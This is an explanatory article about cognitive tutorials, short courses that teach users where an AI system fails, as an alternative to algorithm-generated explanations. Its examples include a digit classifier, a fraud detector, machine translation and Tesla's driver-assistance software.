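# Cognitive tutorials and experiential learning as alternatives to algorithm-generated explanations

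## What cognitive tutorials are

A cognitive tutorial is a short training course that teaches people how a particular AI system works, where it fails, and how to work around its failures. The psychologists Gary Klein and Shane Mueller developed the idea with colleagues, mostly within explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to their users. Most researchers in that field write algorithms that generate explanations. Klein and Mueller's group proposes that people observe what a system gets wrong, then teach users about those errors through worked cases and practice. The group sometimes offers this as a supplement to algorithm-generated explanations and sometimes as a replacement.

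### A 4 that comes out as a 9

In *Explicit Rule Learning*, a dissertation supervised by Mueller, Linja (2023) worked with a simple program that classifies images of handwritten digits. It classified 89.2% of test images correctly. Some of its errors followed a pattern. It labelled some 0s as 6s and some 1s as 5s, and often labelled a 4 as a 9 when the writer had closed the top.

A user who wants one of these errors explained might get a heat map, a common kind of explanation that colours the parts of the image that were critical for the decision. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to make it: an algorithm blanks out different regions, checks how the decision changes, and marks the regions whose removal changes it substantially. For a closed-top 4, the colour would probably gather around the join at the top. The user learns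 what mattered in this image but still has to guess whether the next closed-top 4 will be misread too, how often that happens, and whether open-top 4s are read correctly. Someone who studied fifty heat maps might well work this out, but they would be doing most of the explaining themselves.

A lesson about the same program starts with the rule that the program often labels a 4 with a closed top as a 9. Below the rule, the lesson shows some closed-top 4s that the program labeled 9, some cases where the rule fails, and how often the rule holds. Linja puts all this on one page, called a rule card. The learner then practices by predicting the program's label for a new image and finds out at once whether the prediction was right and why. Afterwards, the learner can predict what the program will do before it produces an output, which a heat map can't help with because it needs an output to explain.

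The rule does not explain any single decision, and a closed-top 4 that the program gets right is an exception to it. People can also write a card only for a failure they have noticed, whereas an algorithm can draw a heat map for any image.

(Digits are a slightly odd illustration, because anyone can read a 4. A person who sees both the image and the label needs no training to catch the error. The training has more to offer where the user can't check the answer at a glance, as when someone runs a letter through a translation program into a language they don't read.)

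### Terms

A computed explanation is an algorithm-generated account of a model or one of its outputs. Examples include heat maps, lists of weighted features ("income counted most, then length of employment"), and generated rationales, which give reasons in sentences.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a bank model's refusal of a particular application. A global explanation covers the system's behaviour in general, such as which facts about applicants most influence the model's decisions. Algorithms can produce both kinds, and their global explanations include pictures of the features that the inner layers of a neural network respond to. Linja classes cognitive tutorials as global too, although, as Mueller and colleagues point out, they rely on particular cases to teach their general lesson. If a taught rule beats a heat map in an experiment,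 that could be because the rule was global, in which case a good global explanation from an algorithm might have done as well.

Few researchers have directly compared local and global explanations. Mueller and colleagues cite Alam, who did so in 2020 with a simulated medical diagnosis system. Local justifications raised people's immediate satisfaction with the system's decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood it. These measures record how people felt about the system, not whether they used it any better.

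A mental model is a user's set of beliefs about how a system works, how it fails, how to make it work and how people get confused by it. Even a very simple mental model can be useful. A novice who knows nothing about memory or disks can still correctly predict that switching off a computer before saving will lose the work. A wrong model misleads the user. Someone who thinks a translation program looks up words one at a time, for example, will search for its mistakes in the wrong places.

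A boundary condition is a circumstance in which a system's behaviour changes, especially from reliable to unreliable. The closed top of the 4 is one. Linja gives a better example from everyday life, using a sample rule by which a fraud-detection system flags a card as stolen when it is charged in two countries within two hours. The rule is usually sensible, but it becomes unreliable where the two countries' shops are a short drive apart. A customer can easily eat in Sault Ste. Marie, Michigan, and buy petrol in nearby Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario.

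Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An analyst who relies on the fraud detector appropriately blocks the card when a thief made the second charge and clears it when the customer merely crossed the bridge. Blocking the card in both cases is overreliance (following wrong advice), and clearing it in both is underreliance (rejecting right advice). Training can eliminate one error by causing the other, so a study that counts only one can make a bad training method look good.

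Two other outcomes are easy to confuse with appropriate reliance. Prediction is the ability to anticipate what the system will output, and trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Mueller and colleagues argue that an explanation should produce justified trust and justified mistrust, rather than simply raise trust, so that people know which jobs to give the machine and which to keep. In Linja's last study, on Tesla's driver-assistance system, people predicted the car's actions better where they had received training, but their average trust in it fell over the same session. Whether that drop was desirable depends on how much trust the system deserved, which a trust questionnaire doesn't measure.

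Experiential learning means learning about a system by using it, varying its inputs and seeing it succeed and fail. Users can do this through exercises in a tutorial or by exploring on their own. Onboarding is any training a person receives before starting to work with an AI system. Most cognitive tutorials are therefore onboarding, but plenty of onboarding doesn't cover the system's failures.

### How the proposal developed

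Klein came to AI from the study of expertise. In the 1980s Klein and colleagues found that experienced firefighters recognised patterns and imagined what would happen next, rather than weighing up the features of a scene one by one. Experienced users of a software tool similarly learn which inputs cause trouble and what to do about them, but few write this down.

Mueller and Klein (2011) first made this proposal for software in *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools*, an article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They argued for experiential methods, in which people try the tool, watch it succeed and fail, and above all learn its boundary conditions. They proposed teaching this through an "Experiential User Guide". The idea predates most of the algorithms it now competes with, including the best-known methods of drawing heat maps for neural networks.

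Those algorithms multiplied during the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Mueller and Klein worked in the programme with Robert Hoffman, who studies how people work with complex machines, and William Clancey, who had written on explanation in the expert systems of the 1980s. The team's literature review for DARPA, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), gathered decades of research on explanation and tutoring. In one experiment it covers, by Kulesza and colleagues in 2012, people who received some introductory instruction about a music recommender quickly built sound mental models of it. In 2021 the team wrote a guide to authoring cognitive tutorials as a technical report for the programme.

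In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller and colleagues write that developers typically start from an assertion about what makes a good explanation (for example, that it should be simple), build an architecture around it, and never show that the assertion was justified or that the result helps anyone. They also cite a 2020 finding by Kaur and colleagues that people typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers intended. Hoffman and colleagues (2023) add that many machine-generated explanations are superficial and give users only hints about how the system works.

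These are fair criticisms, and at least one of the team's worries also applies to tutorials. Psychologists have documented an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand a complex system. Mueller and colleagues warn that more explanatory material may make a system feel trustworthy without improving understanding. A well-made tutorial could have the same effect. The practice exercises offer some protection, because they show learners when their predictions are wrong.

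Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) gave the proposal its wider framing in *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. By "non-algorithms" they mean methods, tools, interfaces and evaluations that help people understand an AI system, with or without computed explanations. They present three as able to "augment or replace" the algorithms: the cognitive tutorial; the Discovery platform, where users browse a classifier's successes and errors; and Collaborative XAI, in which the users of a system explain it to one another. To augment computed explanations, a tutorial has to add something for people who already have them, while to replace them it has to do at least as well on its own.

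### The AIQ toolkit

Klein's team also took the tutorial outside the university. In February 2021 the training company ShadowBox announced a set of tools called AIQ, short for "Artificial Intelligence Quotient". The intended users include developers, trainers and policymakers as well as the people who work with AI directly. In its *AIQ* announcement, ShadowBox describes the cognitive tutorial as "an up-front tutorial" that gives users a better mental model. The other tools were scales for measuring how explainable a system is and a "self-explaining scorecard", which ranks systems by how much they help users understand them.

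ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes cognitive tutorials more fully and includes the Mental Model Matrix, a four-cell grid for drawing out what users believe about a system. ShadowBox places the tutorial "between an instruction manual and a training module". A manual tells people how to operate the product, and they mostly consult it by keyword after something has gone wrong. A training module is more formal instruction. The tutorial has two narrower objectives: to identify where the user's mental model differs from what the system does, and to condense the lessons that users otherwise learn slowly as they become experts. These lessons cover how to operate the system effectively, its boundary conditions, experts' workarounds, and common user errors. ShadowBox gives the example of machine translation, which many people can use well with little idea of why or how it makes mistakes.

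However, the company's first stated goal for the toolkit is to increase the rate at which people adopt AI systems. On the same page, it also talks about helping users place "appropriate trust" in them. These aims can conflict, because an honest tutorial on a poor system should discourage some people from using it, which would count as a failure under the first goal.

### The clinic

The most recent extension of cognitive tutorials is to healthcare. In *Beyond Algorithms*, Mamun, Novak and Salwei (2026) argue that explanations of how an algorithm works may help its developers but often do little for clinicians, patients and caregivers in real clinical situations. They adapt cognitive tutorials and Collaborative XAI for these groups, and use SEIPS 2.0 and 3.0 to decide where each method belongs. These two frameworks from patient-safety research describe healthcare as a system of people, tasks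 and tools and follow the patient's journey through it. The paper provides a design guide with two short vignettes.

Clinicians may use the same system every week and have a reason to learn how it behaves, whereas a patient may see its output only once, while frightened, and have no plans to become an expert. Mamun and colleagues draw on qualitative studies in which patients preferred explanation through conversation and caregivers struggled with unclear or incomplete outputs. The patients' preference seems to favour Collaborative XAI, or a short conversation with a nurse, over a tutorial given before the patient has any questions.

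### Forms a tutorial can take

Linja lists about ten forms, several of them close relatives, and an author can mix them. Machine translation will do for illustration, with a mistake that Linja uses in a sample rule: "She caught a cold" comes out as "She captured a cold". (A good current translator would get this one right.)

- A walkthrough takes the user through a single case from input to output and stops where it went wrong, here at the idiom that the program rendered literally.
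- A forced-choice scenario makes the user commit to an answer first: which of these two sentences will the program mistranslate?
- With induced errors, the user sets out to make the program fail, for instance by adding slang to a plain sentence until the translation breaks, and then tries to work out what broke it.
- Contrasting cases set two similar inputs with different results side by side, such as "caught a cold" and "caught a ball". A longer version makes a series of small changes that leave the result alone, and then one that tips it.
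- A cheat sheet puts the known trouble spots on a page, each with its workaround ("replace idioms with plain words"), for use during the work itself.
- In a comparison with an expert's answers, the user decides how to handle a new problem and only then sees what an expert did and why. The ShadowBox method, from which Klein's company takes its name, works this way.

Linja's list also includes rule training, which the card for the closed-top 4 uses, and its reverse, "untraining", which helps people drop a rule that is wrong or out of date.

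### What a test would have to show

To test whether this training improves appropriate reliance more than computed explanations do, an experimenter could give one group a tutorial and another group computed explanations, have both work with the same system, and count how often each follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Testing the claim that tutorials can augment the algorithms requires a third group that gets both. The experimenter also has to control for time, because people who spend an extra twenty minutes on a tutorial before the work begins may do better just from having spent longer with the system.

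Linja's digit studies, the most direct tests of rule cards, compare rules with examples alone and with no training, and they measure prediction. They can show that people learn what a tutorial teaches, but not whether those people then use the system's advice better than people given a heat map. Evidence on that comes mostly from other researchers, many of whom don't call what they teach a cognitive tutorial.

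## Deciding what to teach and what to leave to computed explanations

A tutorial takes up experts' time and then users' time, whereas an algorithm can explain every output as it appears. An author therefore needs some reason to expect that teaching will do what a computed explanation won't. Klein, Mueller and their colleagues give that reason in pieces across several papers. Put together, it has four premises:

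- Users build their own account of a system, whatever anyone shows them.
- Explanations of single cases seldom add up to knowledge of the system's limits.
- Failures, and the reasons for them, teach more than displayed features do.
- People who understand a system better rely on it better.

If all four conditions hold, someone should collect the failures, work out their causes and teach them. There is less evidence for the items further down the list.

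### People fill the gaps themselves

In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) reject what they call the "spoon feeding" view, in which an algorithm delivers an explanation and the user absorbs it. They argue that people start explaining a system to themselves from the first instruction they receive, sometimes carefully and sometimes just enough to continue working.

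In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model's score for Alex, an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three computed explanations: a list of how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered the score, the smallest changes that would have led to a different score, and curves showing how the score would move as a single fact changed. People generally read correctly what each explanation contained. When they needed something it didn't contain, they made up an answer, rarely noticing that the explanation didn't provide one. Four of the nine assumed that the list also showed which way Alex should change each fact, which it can't establish. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which facts had mattered most, which the curves don't show. Seeing all three explanations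 side by side didn't reliably help, because people settled on a favourite and used the others to confirm it or ignored them.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that flags when the explanation on the screen can't answer a question, says why, and shows another explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who afterwards answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. Among those who worked with the list of contributions, people who had seen only the explanation got 49.3% right, compared with 61.5% for those whose chatbot flagged the limits but offered no second explanation, and 76.0% for those with the full chatbot. For the curves, the figures were 40.1%, 49.2% and 72.0%. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", so people could have scored higher just by being more suspicious, but those with the full chatbot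 also did better on the other four. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, which could explain some of their lead over the explanation-only group, but hardly the gap between the two chatbots.

So people do build their own accounts, but this supports tutorials less than it might seem to, because tutorial readers fill gaps too. Someone who has learned three failures may well assume that there are only three. The study better supports finding out what people wrongly infer and then correcting it explicitly. Xuan and colleagues wrote the chatbot's notes on each explanation's limits in advance, and included misreadings that had come up in the interviews. Someone writing a cognitive tutorial does much the same for the AI system itself.

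### From single cases to the system's limits

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave people a table of sixteen loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. The researchers calculated these contributions with SHAP, a popular method that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the facts given to the model. Participants could call up more requests and try out invented ones. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

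The online group's average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale once they had the colours. Participants then answered eight questions about the model's predictions. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the supervised group 2.85, while guessing would have given 1.86. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding at 3.64, lower than before they had any explanation. No group took the test without the colours, so the study can't show how much of the small gain over guessing came from the explanations.

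Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest what went wrong. They made rules from only some of the relevant facts. For example, they might conclude that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and miss that another fact, such as gender, also had an effect. Some couldn't decide when an odd case was worth generalising from.

However, the online group had spent under four minutes exploring the explanations, and the supervised group about ten. A loan officer will see thousands of cases in a year, and *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) notes that users can learn how a model works by viewing many single-case explanations over time. The premise is probably true for an afternoon's use, but less so over a career. A tutorial might still help users learn faster, particularly where mistakes made while learning are expensive.

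The generality of the computed explanation also matters. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares two kinds of counterfactual explanation, which show what would have changed the result, either as a single value (an income of 42,000, say) or as a range. Compared with no explanation, ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model, but single values did not. A range supplies some of the generalisation that Chromik's participants had to make for themselves. Even so, the improvement carried over only partly to predicting the AI's decisions.

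### Failures and the self-explanation scorecard

Mueller and colleagues rank types of explanation on a "self-explanation scorecard" by how much each helps users work out the system for themselves. The fraud detector described earlier, which flags a card as stolen when it is charged in two countries within two hours, can illustrate all eight levels.

1. **None.** The analyst sees "card blocked" and has to guess why.
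2. **Features.** The screen highlights two charges, one in Michigan at 19:10 and one in Ontario at 19:55.
3. **Successes.** The analyst sees past cases that the detector got right, such as a stolen card charged in Chicago and, forty minutes later, in Lisbon.
4. **Mechanisms.** A paragraph describes how the detector works in general: it compares each new charge with the card's recent ones and sends suspicious pairs to an analyst.
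5. **AI reasoning.** The analyst sees the rule itself, with its two countries and two hours.
6. **Failures.** The analyst sees the customer who had dinner in Sault Ste. Marie, Michigan, bought petrol across the bridge and had the card blocked.
7. **Comparisons.** The same customer buys the petrol three hours after dinner, or at an equally distant station in Michigan, and the detector flags neither.
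8. **Diagnoses of failures.** The rule uses the border and the clock but takes no account of distance, so it will misfire wherever two countries' shops are a short drive apart. This level also includes letting the analyst enter invented charges to make the detector fail.

With only the failure to go on, an analyst might conclude that the detector has trouble with petrol stations. The diagnosis lets the same analyst expect trouble between Detroit and Windsor without having seen a case from there. (A sharp analyst could get that far from the rule alone. The detector is unusual in having a rule that fits in a sentence, and most image classifiers offer nothing of the kind.)

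Mueller and colleagues suppose that higher levels generally give users more relevant information, but they do not claim that the order shows which level will work best in a particular case. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) later revised the scale in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*. They placed failures below AI reasoning, dropped mechanisms as a separate level, turned comparisons into "exploration", and added a top level at which the user's feedback improves the system. They based these changes on discussions with developers and on scoring 34 published systems, not on tests with users. Hoffman and colleagues leave open whether explanations at higher levels give people richer mental models. They had little evidence to check the order against, since only 11 of the 165 reports they began with described experiments with human participants.

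The scorecard therefore works best as a checklist. An author can use it to identify what users already get from the screen and what they still lack, without assuming that level 8 is better than level 5.

Some indirect evidence supports teaching causes along with failures. Xuan and colleagues cite research by Rich and colleagues in which people revised a mistaken belief more successfully when the correction came with an explanation than when they only learned that the belief was wrong. But causes are hard to find. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) proposes galleries of failure cases to help users spot systematic mistakes, but notes that indicating where a failure comes from is more complicated.

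A course can also introduce failures too early. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues warn that contrasts may help only people who already know what the system normally does, and that failures without that background may frustrate users and make them distrust the system. An analyst whose first ten examples are all wrongly blocked cards gets a poor idea of the detector. A tutorial probably has to start with successes, even though they rank only at level 3 on the scorecard.

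### From understanding to reliance

Mueller and colleagues state flatly that understanding leads to appropriate trust and reliance, but they cite no test of this. The closest evidence from users is the 2012 music recommender study, in which people gained better control of the recommender as their mental models improved. However, controlling a recommender is a different skill from knowing when to reject its advice.

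The step fails if an analyst who has learned about the bridge starts clearing every flag from Sault Ste. Marie, including real thefts, replacing overreliance on the AI with underreliance. A lesson that also gives the share of these flags that are real thefts might prevent this, but the analyst would still have to tell thefts from false alarms. Computed explanations have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a trial with over 1,500 people in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even when those decisions were wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether training does better.

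### What a tutorial leaves out

The most obvious thing a tutorial can't cover is the particular case on the screen. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues list questions that make people want an explanation. A tutorial can answer some of them in advance, such as "What can't it do?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?" Others come up only during the work, such as "What did it just do?" The analyst who has learned about border towns still has to see that this particular flag came from charges on either side of a bridge. The lesson is of no use without the highlighted features, which rank near the bottom of the scorecard.

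Computed explanations can in principle also expose failures that nobody has found yet, which a tutorial can't cover. For example, if the heat maps for a bird classifier keep highlighting the branch instead of the bird, something is wrong. But a user has to notice the pattern, and *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) finds limited empirical evidence that explanations enable users to identify a model's errors.

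Teaching also takes time to prepare. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) repeats an estimate that one hour of instruction from an intelligent tutor, a program that evaluates learners as they solve problems, takes 200 to 300 hours to develop. A set of rule cards needs no such program and should take far less time, but somebody who knows the system well still has to find the failures and check the rules. Users also have to spend time learning, and an informant in *Questioning the AI* (2020) couldn't imagine doctors thinking "I'm so busy, let me read more about this AI."

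Computed explanations can also require training. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged explanations of a credit model against the requirements of European data protection law. They found that its global SHAP explanations did not help them understand the model, and one remarked that a user would need additional training to interpret them. An organisation that adopts such explanations to avoid training its staff may therefore still have to teach them how to interpret the explanations.

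The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a good computed explanation can supply the tutorial's own material. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a language model explained points at which a program's behaviour changes, and participants wanted more pairs of examples from close to the boundary. A tutorial on boundary conditions needs the same kind of pairs, and software can produce them easily. An expert would still be useful for choosing among them, working out why the behaviour changes and setting practice, but would no longer have to collect every case by hand.

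Mueller and colleagues would probably accept most of this. One of their design principles is that "Combined methods are necessary". They suggest that a set of related heat maps may be more powerful than either examples or heat maps alone. They also write that an algorithm's raw output is rarely a useful explanation without accompanying instructions, tutorial activities or comparisons. On that view, a tutorial would often teach people to use computed explanations, and its author has to decide how much to teach directly and how much to leave to those explanations.

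### How much of the mechanism to teach

Tutorial authors must also decide how much detail to give about how the system works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) divide this choice into soundness and completeness. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

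The researchers built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes, collected artists from them, and then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each heard up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The most sound version described the real set of trees. A less sound one described a single tree that imitated the set, and the least sound used a single feature, such as loudness. More complete versions showed more of the similar listeners and the system's confidence, and the most complete added a flowchart of the whole process. The researchers tested four combinations of soundness and completeness and scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10.

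Most of the people who got the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to strike the best balance. People with the fullest and most truthful version took three of the top four places. Truthful but incomplete explanations also did badly. People found them demanding, had more questions and came away with some of the worst mental models. Complete but simplified explanations produced the second-best average score, and people found them the most worth the effort but trusted them least. One participant couldn't see why the explanation kept coming back to loudness.

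Only four or five people tested each version, so these results are only suggestive. Kulesza and colleagues also measured trust in the explanations, not reliance on the recommendations. Still, the results suggest that an author who has to cut something would be sensible to simplify the parts before leaving any out, and to stop before the simplification looks false. For the fraud detector, that means giving a rough account of everything between the charge and the blocked card rather than an exact account of the two-hour threshold.

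Other designers have made the opposite choice. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) explained the hints in a tutoring program that combined three algorithms, and sacrificed completeness where a full explanation would have been too complex. This was meant as a first version to test. Some evidence supports the choice. In a 2018 experiment with 100 people, which *A Comprehensive Perspective* also covers, longer explanations with more separate ideas slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

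Every participant in Kulesza's study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs in front of them. This result may be more useful to tutorial writers than the scores. Listing a system's inputs evidently doesn't stop people from assuming it has others, so the tutorial should also name the missing inputs that people are most likely to assume. For a fraud detector, these might include the travel plans a customer gave the bank by phone.

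### Choosing for a particular task

Experiments on when to use which method are scarce, so the advice below is mostly inference from the arguments and studies above.

A lesson about specific errors can become false when the developer updates the system. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues note that people need new explanations of systems that keep learning. Hoefer, in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, argues that the uncertainty and dynamism of systems built on large language models make accurate mental models harder to form. A computed explanation can come from the current version each time. When a system keeps changing, it makes sense to teach what changes slowly, such as which information the system never receives and how to read its explanations.

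Whether training is worth the time depends on how often people will use it. A fraud analyst can apply what they learn in an hour's tutorial to thousands of flags, but someone who applies for one loan has no such use for it and mostly wants to know what to change before applying again.

Whether users can check the output also matters. Those who can, as with the digits, need little teaching or computed explanation. When they can't, a computed explanation is useful if it gives them something else to check. The analyst can't see whether a card is stolen but can look up how far apart the two shops are. A heat map of the words gives the sender of the translated letter nothing to check, and a warning about idioms beforehand would help more.

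These considerations can pull in different directions:

| Task | What to provide |
|---|---|
| Stable system, frequent use, output hard to check (fraud flags) | Both: a tutorial on failures and their causes, with the features of each case on the screen |
| Stable system, frequent use, output easy to check (reading digits beside the original image) | A cheat sheet at most |
| Changing system, frequent use, output hard to check (an assistant built on a language model) | Both: computed explanations from the current version, and a short tutorial on its missing information and how to read the explanations |
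| Rare use, explanation gives the user something to check or change (a loan refusal) | A computed explanation, with a note on what it can't show |
| Rare use, nothing the user can check (one translated letter) | A one-line warning with a workaround, placed where the user types |

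## Finding where the system fails and what users misunderstand

A tutorial author has to find the system's failures and also learn what users believe about the system, because a failure that everyone already expects doesn't need a lesson. Klein's group uses the Mental Model Matrix to keep track of both.

### The Mental Model Matrix

This four-cell grid grew out of a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators. Joseph Borders, Gary Klein and Ron Besuijen had defined a mental model only as someone's understanding of how a thing works. Borders writes in *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* that the study led them to add failures, workarounds and confusions. A study of eight operators in one industry can't establish what mental models consist of in general, but the grid is still useful as a list of questions.

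The version on ShadowBox's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient* page has rows for the system and the user, and columns for capabilities and limitations. The grid below covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and navigates while the driver supervises. It describes FSD in late 2021, when many drivers first tried it, and most entries draw on their reports.

| | Capabilities | Limitations |
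|---|---|---|
| System | **How it works:** cameras feed a neural network, which plans a path using lane lines, kerbs, signs and other traffic. | **How it fails:** on a residential road without painted lines, it tends to drive down the middle. On a highway, it sometimes slows sharply with nothing ahead. |
| User | **How to make it work:** take over and move right when a car approaches. Press the accelerator to override needless braking. | **How the user gets confused:** the driver expects the car to keep to its own side, as a person would, or takes the name to mean that nobody has to watch. |

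The entries are more useful when the author can connect them. Linja suggests that without painted lines the car may treat the kerbs as the edges of its lane and centre itself between them. If so, a driver can expect the same trouble on a newly resurfaced street, which a list of past incidents would not include. The author should present this explanation as a guess based on the car's behaviour.

It makes sense to fill in the grid twice, once with the best evidence about the system and once with what users say about it. Each difference between the two versions is a possible lesson. The evidence can come from interviews with experienced users, error counts, deliberate changes to the input, and reports users write for one another.

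### Interviewing experienced users

Interviews are the best way to fill the bottom row, since few experienced users write their workarounds down. Asking these users about particular incidents will probably elicit more detail than a general question about weaknesses. An interviewer might ask when the system last surprised them, what they noticed first, and what a newcomer would have done.

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists and AI experts about software that reads chest X-rays. Both groups thought users need to know roughly how the system produces its output, what it was trained to detect, and what its limits are. One radiologist with 24 years of experience said, "You don't need to understand deep algorithms, just where the answers come from." The point about what the software can detect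 would fit well in the confusion cell. If a program looks only for collapsed lungs, it won't flag a broken rib, and a newcomer could take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

A new system has no experienced users to interview, but according to Linja's guidelines, someone new to it can develop the content of a tutorial within six weeks of use. A newcomer may have an advantage, because people forget what once confused them. However, neither newcomers nor experienced users can reliably say how often a failure happens, because people remember frightening incidents better than uneventful ones.

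### Counting errors

If the author has a set of inputs with known right answers, counting the system's errors is better than relying on memory. Linja's handwritten digits example shows how to count them and how the resulting number can be misleading.

Linja first chose pairs of digits using a confusion matrix, a table of how often the program gives each label to each true digit. For one direction of each pair, such as 0s labelled 6, Linja looked through the images by hand for features that seemed to go with the error. This produced two to five candidate patterns per pair, or about twenty in all. For each pattern, Linja collected 100 images with the feature and 100 without it, and tallied the program's labels. The two patterns with the highest rates in each pair became rules, for a total of eight.

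One failure involves zeros whose writers didn't close the circle. The program read 60 of 100 closed zeros as 0, and 78 of 100 unclosed zeros as 6. A learner who knows only this pattern would predict that the program reads every closed zero as 0 and every unclosed one as 6, and would be right 138 times in 200, or 69%.

That is less impressive than it sounds. If the other 40 closed zeros all came out as 6s, a learner who always answered "6" would be right 118 times in 200, or 59%, so looking at the circle would add ten percentage points. Most of the useful information is in the gap, since "closed means 0" held for only 60 images in 100. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Picking the highest rates also favours patterns that did well by chance, so it would be sensible to check the chosen ones on new images.

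The mix of images matters more. The program's overall accuracy was 89.2%, but in this count it misread at least 40% of zeros of each shape, which is hard to explain unless the sample contained far more errors than usual. Linja chose the images for the experiments so that the program had misread half of them, and told participants to assume that rate.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that the 200 zeros also came from a half-misread pool and that the program read every misread zero as a 6. Suppose also that in ordinary use it misreads 10.8% of zeros, its overall error rate. Errors would then be 50/10.8 = 4.6 times as common in the pool as in use, and correct readings 50/89.2 = 0.56 times as common. Dividing by these ratios turns the 78 errors and 22 correct readings among the unclosed zeros into about 17 and 39. The program would therefore read an unclosed zero as a 6 about 30% of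 the time, compared with 7.5% for a closed one.

Under those assumptions, the gap is still a good warning sign because it quadruples the risk. But a learner who predicted "6" for every unclosed zero would be wrong more than half the time. An author who wants to state how often a failure happens should count it among inputs as they arrive in real use, or at least describe the mix of inputs behind the figure.

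Counting also requires an answer key, and it can't find failures on kinds of input missing from the collection. To teach a pattern, someone has to be able to put it into words, and many errors probably can't be described as simply as "the circle isn't closed."

### Changing the input on purpose

An author can also try to make the system fail by changing one thing in an input it handles well and running it again. Mueller and colleagues point out that this kind of contrast is a small experiment, because if only one thing varies and the result changes, that thing caused the change. Linja's count can't establish cause, since people who leave their zeros open may also write untidily in other ways, which could affect the program's output instead. Closing the gap in the same image and resubmitting it would show whether the gap was the cause.

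Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, did this on a larger scale with six popular image classifiers. They applied 17 visual transformations to pictures from ten categories of tool and compared the classifiers with people. None of the transformations substantially impaired human recognition, and people's mistakes were mostly confusions between tools with similar functions. Almost every transformation made nearly every classifier worse, often catastrophically. Models trained on both original and transformed pictures did better but still made errors.

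The classifiers date from about 2020, so a tutorial on a current system should not copy their failures. The method is still usable, and so is another of the study's findings. People's expectations of how the AI would perform were closer to the pattern of human errors than to what the classifiers did.

*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) uses its title phrase for this tendency to expect a machine's intelligence to work like a person's. For example, some classifiers learned from a standard set of 1,000 categories that included more than 100 types of dog but no general "dog" category. Shown an unfamiliar dog, such a classifier would name a specific breed, perhaps "Chesapeake Bay Retriever", because it had no broader label available. A person who names a breed usually knows something about dogs, so a user could easily take the precise answer as a sign of knowledge. Other systems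 gave labels that were too general. In tests by Mueller's group, a noisy picture of a hammer was often labeled "product" or "metal", which is correct but doesn't help a user looking for a hammer.

An author can easily look for such mismatches by showing newcomers the original and altered inputs and asking what the system will do with each. The cases to teach are the ones newcomers confidently get wrong. If they already expect the system to fail on a blurred photograph, a lesson on blur would waste their time.

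Altering inputs shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will. A classifier may fail completely on upside-down hammers even if no customer ever sends one. The tutorial author also tests only the changes they think of. Algorithms that search for regions of failure can find others, but a person still has to judge whether those regions matter.

### Reading what users report

A system's developer usually knows more about its failures than anyone else, but has little reason to publicise them. Linja makes this point about Tesla, and the company's recent publications fit it fairly well. On its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla reports that cars using FSD had 74–84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking than manually driven Teslas, and that drivers covered nearly two billion miles with the software in 2025. Even if these figures are entirely correct, they are no use for writing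 a lesson, because an average over all those miles doesn't show which roads a driver should worry about.

Tesla does publish the general limitation that the driver must supervise. But Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told shareholders that Tesla would allow drivers to "text and drive, essentially" within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics (Carrier Management, 2026). Six months later, Tesla had not allowed it. A driver who remembered the promise but missed the fine print would have a dangerous misunderstanding to record in the confusion cell.

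Drivers fill some of the gap themselves by sharing problems, answers and workarounds, which is a form of Collaborative XAI. Tauseef Mamun, who worked on the approach with Mueller, argued in 2023 that threaded social media can do much of what developers want from explanation algorithms. A good thread can supply something for every cell of the grid: what the car did, what the driver expected, what warning signs came first, how to recover, and someone's theory about the cause. *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (Mamun and Mueller, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments in which material from such forums helped people anticipate hazards.

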